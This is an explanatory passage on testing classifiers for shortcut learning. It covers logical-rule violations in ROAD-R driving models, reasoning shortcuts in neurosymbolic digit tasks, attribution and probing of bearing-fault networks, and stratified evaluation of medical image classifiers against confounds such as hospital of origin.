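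The six models are also several years old, and later work concentrated on making models obey the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues retrained their models with a penalty for violations, which usually improved the detection score slightly but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Correcting the outputs afterwards removed every violation. In the master's thesis *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R* (2024), Packo tried to save time by using the rules only to fine-tune already-trained models. This brought no significant improvement, but Packo's new correction methods consistently outperformed those from 2022.

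### Whether the dataset's own labels obey the rules

If the annotators' labels broke the rules, the models could have learned contradictions from them. The two papers seem to disagree about whether the labels did. According to the 2022 paper, the labels satisfy all 243 rules in every box, but *Machine Learning with Requirements* states that the training data violate some constraints, such as the rule that a vehicle can't be both incoming and outgoing.

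The difference appears to come from how Giunchiglia and colleagues selected the rules. They wrote a longer list, removed rules that followed from others, and then kept only those that the labels always satisfied. For example, they left out the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because mistakes in the labels broke it. The labels therefore obey the published rules but break some sensible rules that are not among them. The example in the 2023 paper seems to be one of these.

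Contradictory training labels therefore can't explain violations of the 243 rules. But the selection also removed some useful tests, such as the rule that nothing can move towards and away from a car at once, which is true even though some labels contradict it. Engineers who want to test that rule should first correct the labels and retrain the model, because otherwise the model may break the rule only because it learned from an annotator's mistake.

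### What a violation shows about a classifier

If a model breaks a rule that all its training labels obeyed, it has not learned the rule, but it doesn't necessarily rely on a shortcut. The six video models compare each label's score with the threshold separately, so two incompatible labels can both pass this step.

Suppose glare makes a traffic light hard to read, and a classifier gives "red" a score of 0.6 and "green" a score of 0.4. These scores are reasonable for an unclear image, but at a threshold of 0.3 the classifier outputs both colours. This can't happen at a threshold of 0.5 if the scores are consistent probabilities, because the probabilities of two incompatible events sum to at most 1. A contradiction at a threshold of 0.5 or above therefore means the scores are inconsistent, while one at a lower threshold may only be due to the choice of threshold.

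Even at a threshold of 0.5, a missing label may reflect uncertainty between classes rather than a spurious correlation. For example, a classifier might give a distant vehicle a probability of 0.40 of being a car, 0.35 of being a medium vehicle and 0.25 of being a large one. None of these exceeds 0.5, so the prediction contains no road user and breaks the rule that requires one.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* uses health records from UK Biobank, a large British study, to predict each person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, because six years includes the first five. Logistic regression and random forests each broke this rule at least once for about 20% of people. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did so for over 99%.

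These results could occur without a confound. The researchers trained a separate model for each period, so small, unrelated errors are enough to make one prediction lower than the one before. This can happen nine times in each patient's ten predictions, and even a tiny decrease breaks the rule. As with the video models, more accurate models weren't necessarily more consistent. The random forests broke the rule least often but were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

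### Comparing violations across levels of a confound

Engineers can link violations to a particular confound by comparing how often the violations occur at different levels of that confound. Suppose the cars ahead were usually stopped when a light was red in the training videos. A classifier might learn to use both the lamp and the stopped cars as cues. When a light has just turned green but the cars have not yet moved, the lamp indicates "green" and the stopped cars indicate "red", so the classifier may output both.

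The table gives invented results for two classifiers, each tested on the same 400 traffic lights.

| Classifier | Both colours, cars stopped ahead | Both colours, road clear |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 of 200 | 22 of 200 |
| B | 42 of 200 | 3 of 200 |

Both classifiers break the rule for 45 lights, so the overall violation rate can't distinguish them. Classifier A breaks it about equally often with and without stopped cars, so stopped cars are an unlikely cause. Classifier B's violations depend on the stopped cars or on something correlated with them. For example, the camera may be farther from the light when traffic is queueing, so the engineers should compare lights of similar size and visibility.

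They can then look up the true colour of the 45 lights for which classifier B gave both labels, which is less work than labelling all 400. If nearly all of those lights were green, the extra label was usually "red", as we would expect if the classifier used the suspected shortcut. Editing the cars out of the images, with a sham edit as a control, would give more direct evidence. The published ROAD-R results can't be used for a comparison like this, because they are reported for different models and thresholds but not for different scene conditions.

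Comparing a classifier's outputs with a logical rule can reveal a confound only if another cue sometimes leads the classifier to a conflicting output. For example, a traffic-light classifier could ignore the lamp and output "red" for stopped cars and "green" for a clear road. It would never output both colours, so it would always obey the rule that a light can't be red and green at once.

### Satisfying a rule by never predicting its condition

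Implication rules allow another kind of false pass. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it holds vacuously whenever P is false. A model that never outputs "crossing" can't break the rule that anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A model that outputs no labels at all satisfies 241 of the 243 ROAD-R rules.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) shows how training can lead to this. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the labels removed from every training image of a 6. Several systems that combine neural networks with logic had to learn the missing digit from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Because the rule was part of the training, the experiment was not a held-out test. The table shows results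 for test images of a 6, averaged over ten runs.

| System | Upside-down 6 classified as 9 | 6 classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, without the rule | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 65.0% | 97.7% |

Semantic Loss never broke the rule, but it didn't recognise any 6s. DeepStochLog recognised nearly all the 6s, but could have broken the rule for up to 2.3% of the images. A tester who looked only at violations across all images would therefore prefer Semantic Loss. Overall accuracy can also be high despite this failure, because only about one digit in ten is a 6. NeurASP was 87.6% accurate across all digits without recognising any 6s.

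Testers can avoid this mistake by calculating the violation rate only over cases where the classifier outputs P. Semantic Loss would then have no applicable cases, so the rule would count as untested rather than passed. NeurASP's violation rate would rise from 1.2% to 100%, because it never recognised the 6 when the rule applied. DeepStochLog's would be at most about 3.5%.

Even the successful systems had learned the digit 6 imperfectly. When Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment with USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, DeepStochLog recognised only 56.6% of the 6s and their own method recognised 42.4%.

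### Satisfying every rule with the wrong concepts

Many neurosymbolic systems work in two steps. A neural network recognises concepts in the input, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and fixed logical rules then derive the final answer, such as "stop". Developers often train the whole system using only the correct final answers, without labels showing which images contain a pedestrian.

This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the network assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts but still satisfies every rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that detects pedestrians but records them as red lights still makes the car stop every time. If developers later let the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may drive at a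 pedestrian the network has recorded as a red light.

Measuring how often the car stops correctly doesn't reveal this error, and neither does proving that the car always stops for the concept "pedestrian", since the concept may not mean pedestrian. Unlike a shortcut such as the load detector, a reasoning shortcut can arise without a confound. This can happen when the rules treat two concepts the same way, so the training answers don't determine which is which.

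Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count the wrong assignments that a set of rules allows. In their introductory example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3 in that order. Each output must stand for a different digit, and there are two rules:

n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

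The only pairs of digits that add up to 3 are 0 and 3, and 1 and 2. There are two ways to match the pairs of outputs to the pairs of digits, and two possible orders within each pair. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments.

| n₀ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Still valid if n₁ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes (intended) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
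| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No |

Adding the fact that n₁ is 1 forces n₂ to be 2, but n₀ and n₃ can still swap, so two assignments remain. Also adding that n₀ is 0 leaves only the intended assignment. The paper's introduction gives the number remaining after the first fact as four, but the worked example in its appendix gives two. Four would remain after a weaker fact, such as n₁ being either 1 or 2.

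One digit label could not have been enough, since each output has only four possible digits and there are eight assignments to tell apart. In general, if each label has r possible values, distinguishing M assignments takes at least log M / log r labels, rounded up. Here, log 8 / log 4 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed.

The swaps still satisfy the rules partly because no rule connects the two pairs of outputs. But connecting all the outputs doesn't always help. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The orders 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all satisfy these rules. One label is enough to identify the right order here.

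Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for wrong assignments is hard in general. A wrong assignment is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule one out quickly. Still, their search took little more than half a second at most on eight benchmark tasks. Even when each output had to stand for a different concept, only two tasks had no reasoning shortcuts. Two driving tasks had at least 10,000 each, the point at which the search stopped. For these and two other tasks, the researchers derived the rules from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might exclude many of the shortcuts.

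They also tried removing shortcuts by adding one fact at a time. For one of the driving tasks, when outputs were not required to stand for different concepts, this took 21 facts for 21 outputs, so the rules saved no labelling. Better-chosen facts might have reduced the number needed.

### What each added rule contributed

Takemura and Inoue tested whether extra rules help a network learn the right concepts in practice. In a task called MNIST-Half, the systems see pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learn from their sums. The original version has only four sums:

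0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. Suppose the network reads every image of a 2 as the digit x. To get the other sums right, it must read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. All three values must lie between 0 and 4, so x can be 2, 3 or 4. If x is 2, the network reads all three digits correctly. If x is 3, it reads images of 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and if x is 4, it reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and Inoue allow two digits to share a reading. Requiring a different reading for each digit would exclude both wrong assignments.

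They then added as many as three sums, with training pairs that showed them. The table gives the percentage of individual digits that some of the systems classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| | Four original sums | Add 0 + 2 | Add 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Add 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | Add all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid assignments | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
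| NeurASP, sums calculated | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The scores of 41% in the first column fit the theory. Both wrong assignments mislabel every 2, 3 and 4 but label every 0 and 1 correctly, and 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the images of these five digits in the standard MNIST test set. NeurASP and the method of Takemura and Inoue therefore probably learned a wrong assignment in nearly every run.

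Logically, adding 0 + 2 = 2 is enough, because it forces x to be 2, which also fixes the readings of 3 and 4. The sums 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 then add no new information. In practice, the benefit of each sum depended on the system. For the version of NeurASP that calculates sums, adding 0 + 2 made almost no difference, but adding either of the other sums as well raised accuracy above 90%. The version with a list of permitted digit pairs reached 97.4% after adding only 0 + 2.

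Takemura and Inoue's own method improved more gradually. With two added sums, it achieved 80.1% and 81.8%, close to the 80 or 81% that a system would score if it recognised 0, 1, 2 and one more digit. One explanation is that pairing a digit with 0, which the network already recognises, works almost like labelling that digit. Averages over ten runs can't confirm this, since some runs may have learned every digit and others far fewer. Either way, training may not find the valid assignment even when the rules allow only one.

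Judging by their scores, Semantic Loss and DeepProbLog seem to have failed for a reason other than reasoning shortcuts, although Takemura and Inoue attribute these failures to shortcuts as well. Every valid assignment gets 0 and 1 right, so a system that had learned a valid assignment would score about 41% or more. DeepProbLog's 0.2% suggests that it had not learned to satisfy even the original sums.

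Engineers can also list the valid assignments to choose a held-out rule. For example, they could show a network trained on the four original sums images of a 0 and a 2, and check that its readings add up to 2. The readings would add up to 3 or 4 under the wrong assignments, so the test would expose either shortcut. It does require a few images whose digits the engineers know.

Other true rules would miss both. For example, a 3 and a 1 have the same sum as a 4 and a 0. The network's readings add up to (5 − x) + 1 for the first pair and (6 − x) + 0 for the second. Both totals are 6 − x, so the network would pass this test even if it misread every 2, 3 and 4.

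## Comparing a model's explanations with known physics

A classifier can obey every logical rule and still rely on the wrong part of its input. Engineers can check for this with an attribution method, which scores each part of an input by how much it affected the classifier's output. In a vibration recording, the evidence for a bearing fault lies at the fault's characteristic frequency, which engineers can calculate in advance. If a classifier outputs "outer-race fault", most of the attribution should fall at the outer-race frequency and its multiples. This is a held-out test as long as nobody used those frequencies to build or choose the classifier.

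SHAP, a common attribution method, compares a model's scores for different combinations of the input's parts. Suppose a classifier's score for "outer-race fault" depends on two parts of a recording, A and B. The score is 0.1 when the engineers replace both parts with material from other recordings, 0.5 when they keep only A, 0.3 when they keep only B and 0.9 when they keep both. Keeping A raises the score by 0.4 without B and by 0.6 with B, so SHAP gives A the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives B 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference in score between keeping both parts and keeping neither. Other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, calculate how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly.

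### From the raw signal to the envelope spectrum

Many networks for bearing diagnosis take the raw signal as input, so the attribution gives one score for each instant. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used quarter-second signals of 16,000 numbers and found that they could hardly tell from such scores how a network had detected a fault. An engineer diagnoses a bearing from how often the strikes repeat, and no single instant contains that information.

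Each strike makes the surrounding structure ring briefly at a high frequency. The envelope is a curve that follows the strength of this ringing, so it rises at every strike. The frequency spectrum of this curve, called the envelope spectrum, has peaks at the characteristic frequency and its multiples. Engineers have long used the envelope spectrum for diagnosis.

Decker and colleagues found a way to calculate attributions for the envelope spectrum without retraining the network. A signal x(t) can be written as

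x(t) = e(t) cos θ(t),

where e(t) is the envelope and θ(t) is the phase of the rapid oscillation inside it. They put an extra calculation in front of the network that takes the envelope spectrum, converts it back into e(t), multiplies by cos θ(t) and passes the result on. The network receives the same signal as before, but the attribution method now gives a score to each frequency in the envelope spectrum. Because the phase stays fixed, the method gives no score to anything the network reads from it. That could hide a shortcut, such as a ringing frequency that changed when somebody reassembled the test rig.

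They then measured the share of the attribution that falls on the expected frequencies:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over the expected frequencies / Σ |φᵢ| over all frequencies,

where φᵢ is the attribution for frequency i. The expected frequencies were the outer-race frequency and ten of its harmonics, with a tolerance of 2%. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the outer-race frequency of these bearings is about 76 Hz, and the eleven bands cover only about 0.6% of the spectrum. An attribution spread evenly over all frequencies would therefore score 0.6%, so even a fairly small share can be well above chance.

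The experiment used the Paderborn data. Decker and colleagues trained three networks to distinguish healthy bearings from bearings with artificial outer-race damage at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They then tested the networks on bearings damaged in endurance tests, first at the same speed and then at 900 revolutions per minute. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that labels a recording faulty if enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the expected frequencies. In the table, recall is the percentage of faulty recordings detected, and precision is the percentage of "faulty" labels that were correct.

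| Classifier | Recall, artificial damage (training data) | Recall, real damage | Recall, real damage at new speed | Precision at new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 95.6 | 58.1 | 99.4 |
| LSTM network | 99.3 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 99.6 |
| Fully connected network | 99.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Envelope rule | 81.5 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 65.7 |

The three networks performed almost equally well on the training data, but their attributions differed. For faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of its attribution at the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Their recall on real damage followed the same order. The attributions came from training recordings, so an engineer could have used them to rank the networks before collecting any real faults. But with only three networks, the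 two orders would match by chance one time in six.

The share was much lower for faults that the envelope rule missed. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks detect these faults from other characteristics. These could be real signs of damage that the envelope spectrum doesn't show, or traits of the particular damaged bearings, and the attribution can't distinguish the two. This test, like the load rule, is therefore fair only for faults whose strikes stand out.

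A high share can also be misleading. A network trained at one speed could learn to detect 76 Hz without learning that the frequency depends on the speed. Its attributions would fall on the correct frequency at 1,500 revolutions per minute, but at 900 the strikes come at about 46 Hz and it would miss them. This may partly explain why all three networks missed so many faults at the new speed, where their shares were also rather low. Decker and colleagues gave the envelope rule the right frequency for each speed, and its recall stayed high, though they also tuned its threshold separately on each dataset.

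### Simulated strikes at the right and the wrong rate

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023), the same researchers examined properties of the whole signal instead of scoring parts of a recording. They checked whether a network responds to one such property, that strikes repeat at the outer-race frequency.

They simulated strikes as a series of short, fading oscillations. The strikes repeated at the fault's characteristic frequency in 200 signals and at a random rate in another 200. The ringing frequency, strength, rate of fading, noise and starting time varied in both sets, so the repetition rate was the only systematic difference between them.

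The test then has three steps:

1. Feed both sets to the trained network and record its activations, the numbers it calculates internally, just before the output.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The direction that leads most directly from the random-rate side to the right-rate side represents the concept.
3. For real recordings of the fault, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for that fault. The result is the percentage of recordings for which it would.

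In the second step, Decker and colleagues could consistently separate the two sets in only two of the five types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, although all five classified the Case Western recordings accurately. A network can evidently do well on that benchmark without representing the strike rate in this simple form. Decker and colleagues do not describe separating the data by bearing when they split it, so the networks could have achieved some of that accuracy by recognising individual bearings.

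On the Case Western data, DenseNet always responded more strongly than ResNet to the right strike rate, though their accuracy was almost identical. Decker and colleagues would therefore prefer to use DenseNet in a factory. They did not test the two networks on unfamiliar bearings, which would have shown whether this preference was justified.

The results for real damage in the Paderborn data are more informative. A step towards the right strike rate raised DenseNet's score for about 80% of the outer-race recordings but far fewer of the inner-race ones. DenseNet also correctly classified 89% of outer-race recordings (1,013 of 1,136) but only 60% of inner-race recordings (772 of 1,289). This suggests that DenseNet may have classified inner-race faults poorly because it relied less on the strike rate for them.

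### Adding the ringing frequency

The envelope spectrum shows how often strikes repeat (the modulation frequency) but not the frequency at which the structure rings after each one (the carrier frequency). An ordinary spectrum mainly shows the carrier frequency. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate attributions for both at once using the cyclic spectrum, a map with carrier frequency on one axis and modulation frequency on the other. To produce it, they measure how the energy at each carrier frequency varies over time, then calculate the spectrum of that variation.

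They first tried this on simulated signals, for which they knew the right answer. Each signal contained two series of strikes plus noise.

| Series of strikes | Carrier frequency | Modulation frequency | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | All three classes |
| Healthy | Random, 1–4 kHz | Random, 20–200 Hz | Healthy |
| Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | Fault 1 |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | Fault 2 |

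A convolutional network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly. In the examples shown, *CS-SHAP* gave the shared strikes no credit for any class. It gave fault 1's strikes positive credit for "fault 1" and negative credit for the other classes. For a healthy signal, most of the credit went to the absence of both faults' strikes, which makes sense because the healthy strikes had no fixed frequency for the network to learn. Attributions for the raw signal showed none of this clearly.

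The second experiment used Case Western recordings at one load, with one pit size. The network classified all the test samples correctly. For an outer-race fault, the attribution fell on strikes at the outer-race frequency with carriers of about 2.9 and 3.4 kHz, and the 3.4 kHz carrier contributed more. Envelope attributions can't separate the two carriers because they have the same modulation frequency. The outer-race result agrees with physics, but only the modulation frequency is a real test, because the bearing formulas don't predict the carrier, which depends on the structure around the bearing.

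The result for a healthy bearing is harder to interpret. The explanation attributed much of the "healthy" label to a steady vibration at 360 Hz, which is 12 times the shaft speed. The paper lists 12 as the number of rolling elements, but this bearing has nine balls, and nothing in the formulas links 360 Hz to a healthy bearing. The vibration might be a trait of the one healthy pair of bearings in the dataset, or it might be a reasonable indirect clue, because the researchers rescaled every recording to the same overall strength, which makes steady vibration look larger when there are no strikes. To find out, they could filter out the vibration at 360 Hz and check whether the label changes, with a sham edit as a control.

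Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a possible shortcut. For real data, they identified the features that distinguish each class in the recordings, then checked that the attributions matched them. An attribution that correctly revealed a shortcut would pass this check, because a shortcut also distinguishes the classes. They acknowledged that such evaluations often lack an objectively correct answer and depend on human judgement. A third dataset, from a private gearbox, has the same limitation.

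### A predicted frequency for every diagnosis

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* that an attribution map has no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert usually has to judge it by eye. The share that Decker and colleagues calculate partly answers this objection, since the formulas give the expected frequencies. But physics doesn't determine how large the share must be for a classifier to pass.

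Their own network outputs a frequency in hertz along with each label. A user can check how far this frequency is from the theoretical frequency of the predicted fault. On bearings from Paderborn and from Jiangnan University, all with artificial damage, the average error was about 6 Hz. The table shows how often the network's labels were wrong for 18,032 Paderborn samples that it had classified as faulty.

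| Gap between predicted and theoretical frequency | Samples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 (0.03%) |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 (0.52%) |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 (1.67%) |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 (15.31%) |

A large gap is thus a useful warning that a label may be wrong. A random wrong label had a larger gap than a random correct one 97.0% of the time for Paderborn and 87.1% for Jiangnan (the AUROC). The network's confidence score did better, with AUROCs of 98.3% and 96.9%, but the gap still added some information. Among Paderborn labels with a confidence above 0.99, 7 of 905 were wrong when the gap exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it was smaller.

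This is not a held-out rule test, however, because Chen and colleagues trained the frequency output on the theoretical values. The label and the frequency also come from the same internal features. If the network recognises a particular bearing, it can output both "outer-race fault" and 76 Hz without detecting any strikes. Their samples overlap by half and they did not split them by bearing, so the network could have learned to do this.

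The samples are also too short to measure the strike rate in the ordinary way. Each Paderborn sample lasts 16 milliseconds, enough for about 1.2 outer-race strikes. Chen and colleagues presume that the network infers the frequency from other features related to the fault type and speed, such as how quickly the ringing fades.

To keep the network from simply looking up a frequency for each label, they stretched or compressed half of the training samples by a random factor and adjusted the target frequency to match. On the Jiangnan data, which include three shaft speeds, the network's average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best fixed frequency for each label, so the network uses some information about speed. But stretching a recording changes both the strike rate and the structure's ringing frequency, and the network could learn to use either. A real change of speed alters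 the strike rate but leaves the ringing frequency much the same. Simulated signals with a constant ringing frequency and different strike rates, like those in the concept study, would be a better test.

The check also misses some errors because the predicted label and the predicted frequency are both wrong but consistent with each other. The network labelled 182 faulty Paderborn samples "healthy", and in most of the inner-race cases it also predicted a frequency close to the value it had learned for healthy bearings.

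### Information that a network contains but does not use

Suppose a network calculates two internal numbers from each recording, s for the strength of the strikes and L for the load, and its fault score is

0 × s + 1 × L.

Engineers who examine the network can recover s perfectly, but s has no effect on the label, which still depends on the load. Finding physical information inside a network therefore doesn't show that its outputs depend on that information.

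The concept study contains a likely example. In the Paderborn recordings with artificial damage, the activations of DenseNet and ResNet separated the right strike rate from random ones. But shifting the activations towards the right rate raised the correct fault's score for at most about half of the recordings. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks used other patterns to classify these recordings.

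Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a physical quantity from a network's activations. A second problem with probes is that fitting one can change what it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, using simulators, which predict how physical systems evolve, rather than classifiers. They compared a linear readout, which leaves the network frozen, with fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to predict the quantity. As a control, they fitted a linear readout to the raw input, since predicting a quantity that is easy to calculate from the input would not show that the network had learned anything.

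The table gives the average percentage error on conditions outside the training range, measured on gravitational force for the orbits and internal energy for the two stellar simulations.

| System | Linear readout of raw input | Linear readout of frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | 65.2 | 24.5 | 81.5 |
| Red supergiant star | 88.2 | 18.2 | 21.1 |
| Supernova explosion | 142.1 | 140.4 | 18.3 |

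For the orbits, force values read out from the frozen network's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had the same star mass, and the network's internal information about speed and distance became weaker. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuned result would wrongly conclude that the original network had learned nothing about gravity.

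Fine-tuning had the opposite effect for the supernova. The original network predicted the explosion badly, and the frozen readout recovered almost no usable information about energy. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3%, though this figure varied widely. The improvement came from the new training, so the fine-tuned result alone would have hidden the original network's failure.

In the early layers of the orbit network, a more flexible probe found information that the frozen linear readout missed. A failed linear readout therefore shows only that the information is not there in a simple form.

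The same concern applies to the network that outputs a frequency with each diagnosis. Its frequency output and classifier were trained together, so its accuracy doesn't show what an ordinary bearing classifier would have learned. To find out, engineers could freeze an ordinary classifier, fit a linear readout of the strike rate using some bearings, and test it on other bearings at other speeds. Success would show that the classifier contains information about the strike rate, but engineers would still need to test whether the label depends on that information.

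### Intervening on the network

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, test whether a network uses physical information by changing its activations. Their network converts recordings of a person's movements into the radar signal that the movements would produce. The relevant rule is the Doppler law,

f = 2v / λ,

where f is the shift in the radar signal's frequency, v is the speed towards or away from the radar, and λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither f nor v appears in the training data.

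The researchers multiplied the speed of the recorded movements towards or away from the radar by a factor between about −1.16 and 1.16, and left the sideways movement unchanged. The limits come from the fastest movement the radar can resolve. If the speed halves, the frequency shift should halve too. Their score measures how closely the network's output follows this rule over the whole range, where 1 means perfect agreement.

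To find the parts of the network responsible, they ran it on an original movement and on the altered version, then copied activations from the second run into the first. They did this in two ways:

- They copied the activations of only the selected parts. If the output then responds as it would to the altered movement, those parts are sufficient.
- They copied the activations of every other part and left the selected ones as they were. If the response disappears, the selected parts are necessary.

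Nine of the network's 18 components were enough to recover 91% of its agreement with the Doppler law. The network's response to speed depended mainly on how it weighted different moments in the movement. This is stronger evidence than a readout because the researchers changed the network's internal information and observed the effect on its output.

To adapt this to the bearing classifier, engineers could simulate two signals with the same ringing, one with strikes at the outer-race frequency and the other with strikes at a different rate. They would run the classifier on both and copy the strike-rate activations from the second run into the first. If the label "outer-race fault" disappears, it depends on those activations. Changing s this way in the load detector above would have no effect.

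They would also need a control, as with edited recordings. Copying activations can disturb a network by combining numbers that never occur together, so the engineers should repeat the copying with a signal that has the same strike rate but different noise. This second copy should leave the label unchanged. Chen and colleagues note that the parts they identify depend on which physical quantity they alter, so the result would apply only to the strike rate. To test load as well, the engineers would have to repeat the experiment with recordings that differ in load.

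## Re-analysing medical data within confounder groups

Medical researchers often test a classifier by re-analysing existing data, because they can't change a patient's tumour the way engineers can change a machine's load or simulate a fault. In a method called stratification, they divide patients into groups that share a suspected confounder, such as the hospital that took the scan, and score the classifier within each group.

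A stratified test relies on a domain rule. If a classifier detects a disease itself, it should still distinguish patients with the disease from those without it when they all share the confound. For example, if all the patients come from one hospital, the classifier can't tell them apart by recognising the hospital.

### A high score that disappears within groups

Suppose a classifier uses images of tumours to predict whether a gene is mutated. Many of the mutated tumours also have an unusual tissue pattern, and the classifier has learned to detect only the pattern. It outputs "mutated" for 90% of tumours with the pattern and 10% of tumours without it, whether or not the gene is mutated. The table shows invented results for 400 tumours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of mutated and unmutated tumours that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

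| Tumours | Mutated, labelled "mutated" | Unmutated, labelled "mutated" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 144 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 50% |
| Without the pattern | 4 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 50% |
| All | 148 of 200 | 52 of 200 | 74% |

The classifier looks useful overall but does no better than guessing within either group. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this, because the classifier labels 148 of the 200 tumours in each group correctly, or 74%, the same as overall. Accuracy stays this high because most tumours in a group have the label that the pattern suggests. Researchers therefore need a measure that compares mutated with unmutated tumours within each group.

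The AUROC can also be misleading, because in most of the pairs of tumours it compares, only one has the pattern. Suppose a better pattern detector gives every tumour with the pattern the same high score and every other tumour the same low score. Of the 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of a mutated and an unmutated tumour, 64% have the pattern only in the mutated tumour, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 4%, only the unmutated tumour has it, so the ranking is wrong. The other 32% are ties, which count as half. The overall AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the detector has no information about the mutation beyond the pattern. A stratified AUROC, which uses only pairs from the same group, would be 0.50.

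### Hospitals and asthma

In 2018, researchers who had trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays reported that a network could identify an image's hospital system almost without error. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so recognising the hospital helped to predict the label. The pneumonia networks often did worse on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A network can recognise a hospital from a small detail. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the tokens that hospitals place in the field of view of an X-ray, which may cover only a few pixels.

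The same problem can arise when researchers combine data from several studies. *XDEEP-MSI* (2021) concerns colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair lets short repeated sequences change length. MSI was present in 34% of the patients from one source, a hospital, and 7.4% of those from the other, an earlier research project. If each source had supplied the same number of patients, a classifier that recognised only the source would have had an AUROC of about 0.70 overall but 0.50 within each source. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes similar confounds.

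An older case shows how clinical knowledge can expose a shortcut without any new data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was a set of readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records were correct, but hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment kept many of them alive.

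A test set from the same records would have supported the rule, but a doctor who followed it would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made them low-risk. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the readable models, but the researchers considered it too risky to use because it could have learned the same association, along with others that nobody could read.

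### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

Pathologists need a molecular test to find out whether a tumour has a mutation in BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. Researchers have trained networks to predict the mutation from ordinary microscope images, which would be cheaper. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), which changes how the tissue looks. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI.

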